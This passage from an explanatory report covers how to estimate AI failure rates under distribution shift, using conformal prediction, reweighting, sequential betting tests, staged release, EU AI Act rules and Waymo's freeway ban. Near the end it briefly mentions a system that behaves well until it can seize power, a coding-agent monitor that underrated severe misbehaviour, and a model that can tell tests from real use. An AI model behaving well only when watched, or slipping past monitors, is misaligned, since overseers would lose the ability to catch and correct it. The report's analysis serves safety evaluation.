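where $y_i$ is 1 if the model failed test $i$ and 0 otherwise. Evaluators need the test results and both case mixes, but they don't need to know how the model performed in later use. Like the transport formula, the estimate requires overlap and an unchanged failure rate within each kind of case. Statisticians call a change in the case mix alone "covariate shift". According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance without checked outcomes commonly assume a shift of this sort.

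A few large weights can use up most of a sample. Suppose three of 3,000 clean tests concerned tax returns, which make up 10% of later requests. Each tax test gets a weight of 100 and every other test a weight of about 0.9. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tests that would be about as informative:

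$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{3000^2}{3 \times 100^2 + 2997 \times 0.9^2} \approx 278.$$

Even 278 is too high for rare failures. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.1% on the failure rate. But three tax tests without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with failure on up to 63% of tax requests, which would add 6.3 percentage points to the overall rate.

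Some methods reweight calibration cases but cap the weights. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phones, bases its weights on how often each app appears in recent use. Its cap keeps one rare app from dominating the result, but the capped weights no longer match actual use. The paper does not claim that reweighting restores the exact guarantee without further assumptions.

When evaluators don't know the two case mixes, they can train a classifier to tell test cases from later ones. If the classifier gives a case probability $p$ of being a later one, the case's weight is proportional to $p/(1-p)$. This works poorly for whole prompts, whose distribution is too complex to estimate directly, as *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) points out. A classifier that separates the two groups perfectly produces only zero and infinite weights. GPT-5.2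 could distinguish traditional tests from real conversations almost perfectly, so weights based on the whole prompt would be useless for those tests.

Evaluators therefore have to choose features that affect failure, such as the type of task, and ignore those that only show that an input comes from a test. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) develops language model scores that evaluators can reweight in this way to match a deployment's profile.

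Adjusting for observed differences can give wrong estimates if it leaves out a feature that matters. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimates language models' performance on two altered versions of a set of mathematics problems. One version changed only surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic. The adjusted estimates were too optimistic for both versions, especially the one with changed logic. The paper also calculates how poor performance could be if omitted features had a given strength, similar to the tipping-point calculations for drug trials. An evaluator still has to judge what strength is plausible.

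### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to produce a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a model estimates repair costs, and a company knows the true cost in 99 past cases that it did not use to train the model. It sorts the 99 errors by size, finds that the 90th is $400, and reports each new estimate as plus or minus $400. If the new case is exchangeable with the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the interval has at least a 90% probability of containing the true cost.

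For coverage of $1-\alpha$ with $n$ past cases, the margin is the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest error. For a multiple-choice question, the error can be one minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. The prediction set then contains every option whose probability is at least one minus the margin.

This guarantee holds for any model, because a bad model produces larger sets. But it is an average over all cases, so 90% coverage could mean 95% on nine-tenths of cases and 45% on the rest. A company can calibrate separately for a few known kinds of case if it has enough past examples of each. Higher targets also need more data. A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 past cases, and with fewer the set must include every possible answer.

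Tibshirani and colleagues extend the method to covariate shift by weighting the past errors. The new case, with features $x$, also gets a weight, so past error $i$ counts for

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}.$$

The margin is now the smallest error for which all errors up to that size have a total weight of at least $1-\alpha$. The new case also has a weight, but its error is not yet known, so that error counts as infinite.

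They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. When they changed the mix of later cases, coverage by the ordinary method fell from 90.2% to 82.2%. Weighting raised it to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by a classifier. Coverage varied more from trial to trial than without the shift because the effective sample was smaller.

Reweighting can also correct a change in how common each outcome is, if the cases with each outcome look the same as before. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this kind of change "label shift". Using the disease test in another city is an example.

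If overlap is poor and the weights are correct, the weighted method gives a prediction set too wide to be useful, but it doesn't give false assurance. Suppose 99 past cases each have a weight of 1 and a new case has a weight of 21. The past cases then hold 99/120, or 82.5%, of the total weight. This is less than the required 90%, so the set includes every possible answer.

The guarantee is also an average over the collections of past cases a company might have gathered, but the company has only one. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies guarantees for the collection at hand. In one example, the weight is about 21 in a small region and about 0.99 elsewhere. A bound based on the largest weight then effectively divides the collection's size by about 21, even though nearly all of the cases have a weight close to 1.

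Reweighting cases does not help if the same cases now produce different errors. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions. They kept the trained models and the questions the same but changed the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads probability over its possible answers, and the quantization, which reduces the precision of a model's stored weights.

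On one benchmark, coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. It averaged 63.9% when they differed, and 50.8% in the worst case. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the model's most likely option, so a threshold set at a higher temperature can exclude correct answers whose probability has dropped. Other mismatches did little harm or raised coverage. A company that knows which settings it might use can calibrate for each one and apply the most cautious threshold, though this produces larger prediction sets.

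### Bounding the loss of coverage

Weighted conformal prediction requires someone to know or estimate how the case mix has changed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop this requirement. Their users choose weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 in advance, usually giving more weight to recent cases, and the loss of coverage is at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i \, d_{TV}\big(R(Z), R(Z^i)\big), \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + \sum_j w_j}.$$

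Here $Z$ is the series of past cases followed by the new one, $Z^i$ is the same series with case $i$ and the new case swapped, and $R$ lists the model's errors on a series. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the swap changes the probabilities of the errors. Under exchangeability every term is zero, whatever the weights. The bound depends on the model's errors, so users' requests can change a great deal with little loss of coverage if the errors stay similar.

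For example, suppose a company has 1,000 past cases and changed its product 300 cases ago. The 700 older cases might be completely unlike the new ones. With equal weights, the bound on lost coverage is 700/1,001, or about 70 percentage points, which is useless. If each case instead counts for 1% less than the one after it, the bound is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 4.9 \text{ percentage points},$$

so a method that aims for 90% coverage will achieve at least about 85%. The price is an effective sample of about 199 cases instead of 1,000.

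A loss of five points matters much more when the target is high. Barber and colleagues note that the loss adds to the error rate instead of multiplying it, so an intended error rate of 0.1% could become about 5%. A target of 99.9% also requires the weights to add up to at least 999, so the company can't discount older cases by more than 0.1% per step. At that discount, the bound on lost coverage takes about 6,900 cases after the change to fall to 0.1 points. If the company knows when the change happened, it can discard everything older and needs only 999 new cases.

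The method worked well on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, where demand and prices drifted over two and a half years. Coverage was 85.2% with equal weights and 89.0% with more weight on recent data. When the researchers shuffled the records to make them exchangeable, coverage with equal weights rose to 89.9%.

The bound holds for any data, but it is useful only to someone with reason to believe the heavily weighted cases resemble the next one. Barber and colleagues say that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the next case is completely unlike the earlier ones.

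### Error bounds for a new domain

Another line of theory asks how many more mistakes a classifier will make in a new setting, such as a spam filter with a new user. Unlike importance weighting, it does not assume that the right answer for each input stays the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that a yes-or-no classifier $h$ from a given class satisfies

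$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d(S,T) + \lambda,$$

apart from a term for the error of estimating from samples. Here $\varepsilon_S$ is the error rate in the old domain and $\varepsilon_T$ the error rate in the new one. The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how differently the inputs are distributed, as far as classifiers of that class can detect. The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error in both domains of the single classifier that does best across the two.

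Evaluators can measure the first term with old test results. They can approximate the second from inputs alone, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Measuring $\lambda$ requires correct answers for inputs from the new domain.

For example, suppose a spam filter makes no mistakes for its current users. A new user receives exactly the same mix of email but considers newsletters, which make up a fifth of it, to be spam. The error for current users and the divergence are both zero, yet the filter is wrong about 20% of the new user's email. Any single filter must misclassify each newsletter for either the current users or the new one, so $\lambda$ is also 20%. No amount of unmarked email would reveal this, because another new user with the same email might agree with the current users.

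Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough data to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. In their experiments on Amazon reviews, they assumed $\lambda$ was negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for every product. This assumption is reasonable for reviews but relies on knowledge of the subject. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds a similar structure in other bounds, where estimating the last term also usually requires some labeled data from the new domain.

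The bound is also too loose to certify a failure rate. For reviews of books and DVDs, the estimated divergence from clothing reviews was so large that the bound exceeded the error rate of guessing. Its main use was to predict which sources of data would help most. In one illustration based on similar figures, once there were about 3,130 labeled cases from the new domain, it was better to ignore the old data, however much there was.

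### Betting against exchangeability

Evaluators can also test for exchangeability as cases arrive. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) describes tests called conformal martingales, in which an imaginary bettor starts with one dollar and bets that the order of the data matters. Each new case gets a score for how strange it looks beside the earlier ones. Let $p$ be the share of cases so far that look at least as strange, with ties broken at random. Under exchangeability, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the bettor cannot gain an advantage.

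One simple bet multiplies the bettor's money by $1.5 - p$ after each case. The average multiplier is 1 under exchangeability, but the bettor gains if strange cases keep arriving. Nine cases in a row with $p = 0.1$ would turn $1 into $1.4^9$, or about $20.70. By a result called Ville's inequality,

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } c \text{ times the stake}) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

under exchangeability. The bettor's wealth therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the stake, even if someone checks it after every case.

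Ordinary significance tests no longer guarantee their stated false-alarm rate if someone checks them repeatedly as results come in. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to detect changes in the language models that companies use to grade other models' answers. When it applied a common test repeatedly to a moving window of results, the test raised false alarms in 75% of the drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. A betting test kept false alarms within its limit.

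Vovk ran a conformal martingale on 9,298 handwritten digits in their original order. The bettor's $1 grew to about $4.7 \times 10^{18}$, overwhelming evidence that the order mattered. When he shuffled the same digits, the bettor ended with about one cent. A bettor who loses money during a long stable period needs time to recover it after a change, which delays detection. One remedy is to start a new $1 bet with every case and raise an alarm when the total value of the bets reaches $c$. The first false alarm then comes, on average, after at least $c$ cases.

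The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm, because the bettor may be using a poor strategy or a score that misses the relevant change. Changes in the rate of rare failures also take many cases to detect. If a model's failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, even a bettor who knew both rates would typically need around 7,700 checked cases to multiply the stake by 20.

An alarm can also be unnecessary, because cases can change in ways that do no harm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines betting with weighted conformal prediction to avoid such alarms. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If patients become somewhat younger, the method adjusts the weights and raises no alarm. If patients are much older than any in the original data, reweighting fails and the method raises an alarm. It also raises one if a new microbe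 makes children sicker, but a second test that monitors only the patients' characteristics does not, which suggests that the outcomes have changed rather than the mix of patients. In simulations, the method responded correctly to all three kinds of change.

The cause is harder to identify for a language model, because prompts, users, tools, reference documents and refusal policies can all change after release, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) isolates one cause by giving the same prompts to two models and betting that their behavior differs. This can detect a change between versions of a model, but not a change in users' requests alone, because two copies with the same weights will behave alike on the new requests.

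### When the old data contain no similar cases

Suppose a company lets its model pay bills from users' bank accounts, but none of the earlier cases involved a payment. The importance weight for a payment would require dividing by zero. Weighted conformal prediction would return every possible answer, and the bound from Barber and colleagues would allow coverage to fall to zero. A bettor can't detect a change until the first payments arrive.

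All these methods therefore need either overlap with the earlier cases or some data from the new conditions. A little new data can refute an assumption more easily than confirm it. If the company assumes that payments still fail at the old rate of 0.1% and then finds three failures among 300 randomly chosen payments, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because three or more failures would occur only about 0.4% of the time at that rate. If it finds no failures, the rate could still be as high as 1%.

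## Limiting, staging and monitoring use

A company with no evidence about how its model handles payments can prevent it from making any. The company keeps later cases close to the tested ones, or introduces new kinds slowly enough to learn from each step, instead of extending test results to new cases.

Suppose again that a system has passed 3,000 tests without a failure, and that 10% of later cases are of an untested kind. Blocking all of these cases lowers the worst-case bound on the failure rate from 10.1% to 0.1%. If the filter misses one in 20 of them, they will make up about 0.55% of the cases that get through, and the bound becomes

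$$0.9945 \times 0.1\% + 0.0055 \times 100\% \approx 0.65\%.$$

Most of the remaining risk comes from the filter's mistakes, so evaluators have to test the filter too, but they can only test it on unfamiliar cases that somebody has thought of.

### Whether a general-purpose model can have an indication

For an AI system, the equivalent of a drug's indication would name the task, the users, the tools and how closely people supervise the work. Zhao's customer-support system, which answers questions about bills and can't change accounts, comes close to having one. So a product can have an indication even if the model inside it does not.

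A complete indication for the model itself would defeat the purpose of offering it for an open range of tasks. But a developer could publish a partial one that listed the tasks and tools it had tested. Other uses would be off-label, meaning allowed but recognizably untested. Doctors' use of spironolactone in Ontario suggests that people may ignore such a list. AI providers can enforce some limits by withholding a tool or blocking a type of request, whereas a drug company can't make a tablet stop working in a patient with high potassium.

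Providers of general-purpose models restrict use mainly through their usage policies, which list prohibited uses without specifying approved ones.

### Drug-style approval

Some people want regulators to approve the most advanced models before release, as they do with drugs. Developers would have to show their evidence to a regulator with no stake in the product, which could refuse or narrow their claims. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering such a system, although it recommends several other measures first. It also notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved over 800 medical devices that use AI. Approval is therefore workable for AI with a stated medical use, but these devices are a weaker precedent for a model that people also ask about taxes and software.

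One objection is that it is unclear what the regulator would be approving. A company can change a model's instructions and tools without changing its weights, so approving the weights alone would leave out much of what determines whether the model does harm.

Approving each use separately would require millions of tests. Anthropic found more than 3,000 work tasks in one sample of Claude conversations. To bound the failure rate at 0.1% for each task, evaluators would need about 3,000 tests without a failure per task, or about 9 million in all, for a single set of tools. A regulator could approve the model for general use on less evidence, but would then be assuming that untested tasks resemble the tested ones, as the developer does now. Separate approval seems more promising for a short list of uses where failures do serious harm.

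### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union takes a similar approach with its category of "high-risk" AI systems, although providers often assess these systems themselves. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan.

The requirements for these systems depend on their "intended purpose", a concept from product safety law, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines it as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Under Article 9, providers must test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance to suit the intended purpose.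 They must also consider the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

A stated purpose gives people a reference for judging later use, but the comparison can still be difficult. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research center whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical retailer with a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it for every job it advertises, the software is unchanged but the applicants are different. CERRE considers it unclear whether this counts as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment.

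In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to warn if their condition worsens afterwards. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second system sets its alarm thresholds from those risk estimates, so it may now receive inputs outside the range it was tested on. Its performance could get worse even though nobody has changed it.

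The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, according to their capabilities rather than their purpose. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* explains that providers must evaluate models that present "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. This evaluation does not certify the model for any particular job.

Both sets of rules apply when someone gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that turns a chatbot into a recruiting tool takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. The original provider must help, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

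It is harder to say what happens if a company gives all its employees a general assistant and the personnel department starts using it to compare candidates. CERRE points out that a general-purpose system usually has no initial assessment to judge the change against. An agent could also begin doing high-risk work without anyone deciding to use it for that.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but those for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. One reason was that technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk AI, which covers quality management, according to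 the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, since updated.

A private company's system that is already on the market when the rules take effect will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. A gradual change in the cases it handles would probably not be enough.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

Waymo's driverless taxis have a restricted operational domain. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company allowed them on freeways in five areas, including Los Angeles and Phoenix, until November 2026. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on November 5. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic.

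California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Service on city streets continued (Technopolis News, 2026, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*).

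Road type is a practical boundary because it is on the map, so both the company and the regulator can check whether a car has crossed it. A rule against entering construction closures would fit the problem more closely, but the cars were presumably meant to avoid them even before the ban. The regulator therefore had to ban a much larger group of trips, most of which would have been uneventful.

Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered public freeway rides in November 2025. Even so, the state had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents on May 18, 2026, and the incidents recurred despite Waymo's corrective steps. A long record of freeway driving can include too few construction closures to show how the cars handle them.

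To resume freeway rides, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. It plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car, so the cars should encounter more of these conditions while someone is there to intervene.

Allowing city service to continue assumes that the problem is much less serious on city streets, which also have roadworks. This is plausible because traffic is slower there. But the ban changes the case mix a little, since some trips that would have used a freeway now go through the city.

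### Staged release

A company can also limit how much a system is used at first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes Bishop and colleagues' "confidence bootstrapping" method for driverless cars. An assessor uses a record of safe operation to calculate a conservative lower bound on the chance that a limited amount of further operation will also be free of failures. If that bound is high enough, the company goes ahead, and the longer record supports the next stage.

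In a simple version of this reasoning, an assessor is 90% confident that a car will never cause a certain serious failure. If that is wrong, the failure has some unknown probability $q$ on each trip. After $n$ trips without the failure, the chance that the next $m$ trips will also be free of it is at least

$$\min_q \frac{0.9 + 0.1(1-q)^{n+m}}{0.9 + 0.1(1-q)^n}.$$

For a long record, this depends almost entirely on the size of the next stage relative to the record:

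| Trips so far without a failure | Further trips | Highest chance of a failure in the further trips |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 7.1% |

Small stages also limit the damage if the assessor is wrong. A fault that causes an average of one failure in 5,000 trips has about a 14% chance of causing none in the first 10,000. If the company then runs the next 90,000 trips in a single stage, the undetected fault will cause about 18 failures on average, compared with 0.2 in a stage of 1,000 trips.

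Much of the reassurance comes from the initial 90%. Littlewood and Strigini found only about an even chance that software would follow a failure-free run with another of the same length, compared with at least 97.4% here. The 90% has to come from other evidence, such as an analysis of the car's design. Such a figure would be hard to justify for most failures of a language model, which may have a small chance of failing on any request.

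The calculation also assumes that every stage involves the same kinds of cases. Salako and Muhammad assume a stable operational profile within a fixed "slice" of operation, such as dry daytime driving in a city within a narrow range of speeds. A clean record in that slice does not justify expanding to freeways. Releasing a new chatbot feature to a random 1% of users fits the assumption fairly well. Releasing it first to employees fits less well, because the public may use it differently.

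The records also need to distinguish between types of failure. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, of which two are needless interventions and two are failures to intervene when needed. A log that records only the total of four failures doesn't show how many were of the more dangerous type. Salako and Muhammad find that even assessors who try to be cautious with such records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

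### What monitoring can catch

Monitoring after release uses real cases, so it can reveal failures and changes in use that evaluators didn't foresee. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to use what they learn from this monitoring to look for further risks. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by September 2, 2027. Companies can also apply sequential tests of exchangeability to the incoming cases.

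Monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day and gives a wrong refund in one of every 100,000. If the company takes a week to notice, it will have given about 70 wrong refunds, which it can probably correct. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a hospital's records, detecting the mistake immediately won't restore them.

Monitoring can still prevent irreversible harm if less serious incidents usually come first. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries, so the regulator could act before anyone was hurt. If such a system has 30 harmless incidents for every collision, the chance that the first incident is a collision is 1 in 31, or about 3%. If the regulator waits for five incidents, the chance that at least one is a collision rises to about 15%. Monitoring doesn't give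 this protection if the serious failure has no milder form, or if a system behaves well until it has a real chance to seize power.

A company can require someone to approve each irreversible action before the agent takes it. This could prevent even the first irreversible failure, but only if the reviewer notices the mistake. Automated review has the same weakness. OpenAI found that its monitor for coding agents underrated many severe cases of unfamiliar misbehavior.

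Preventing an action also removes some of the evidence about whether it would have done harm. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and the result depends on their assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted. Similarly, a company that blocks every large payment can't learn from its records how well the model would have handled them.

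### The cost in generality

Restrictions also prevent work that the model would have done well. If a provider blocks all requests of unfamiliar kinds, say 12% of the total, and the model would have failed on 1% of those, the provider gives up 99 successful answers for every failure it avoids. That is worthwhile only if one failure does more harm than 99 successes do good, which might be true for medicine doses but probably not for party invitations.

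Providers can often keep more of the benefit by restricting what a model may do instead of what people may ask. An assistant that can draft any payment but not send it is still useful for unfamiliar requests, and the user has a chance to catch mistakes. But the user has to check every payment, which removes part of the reason for using an agent. In Stein's data, however, agents increasingly use tools that can change files or other systems.
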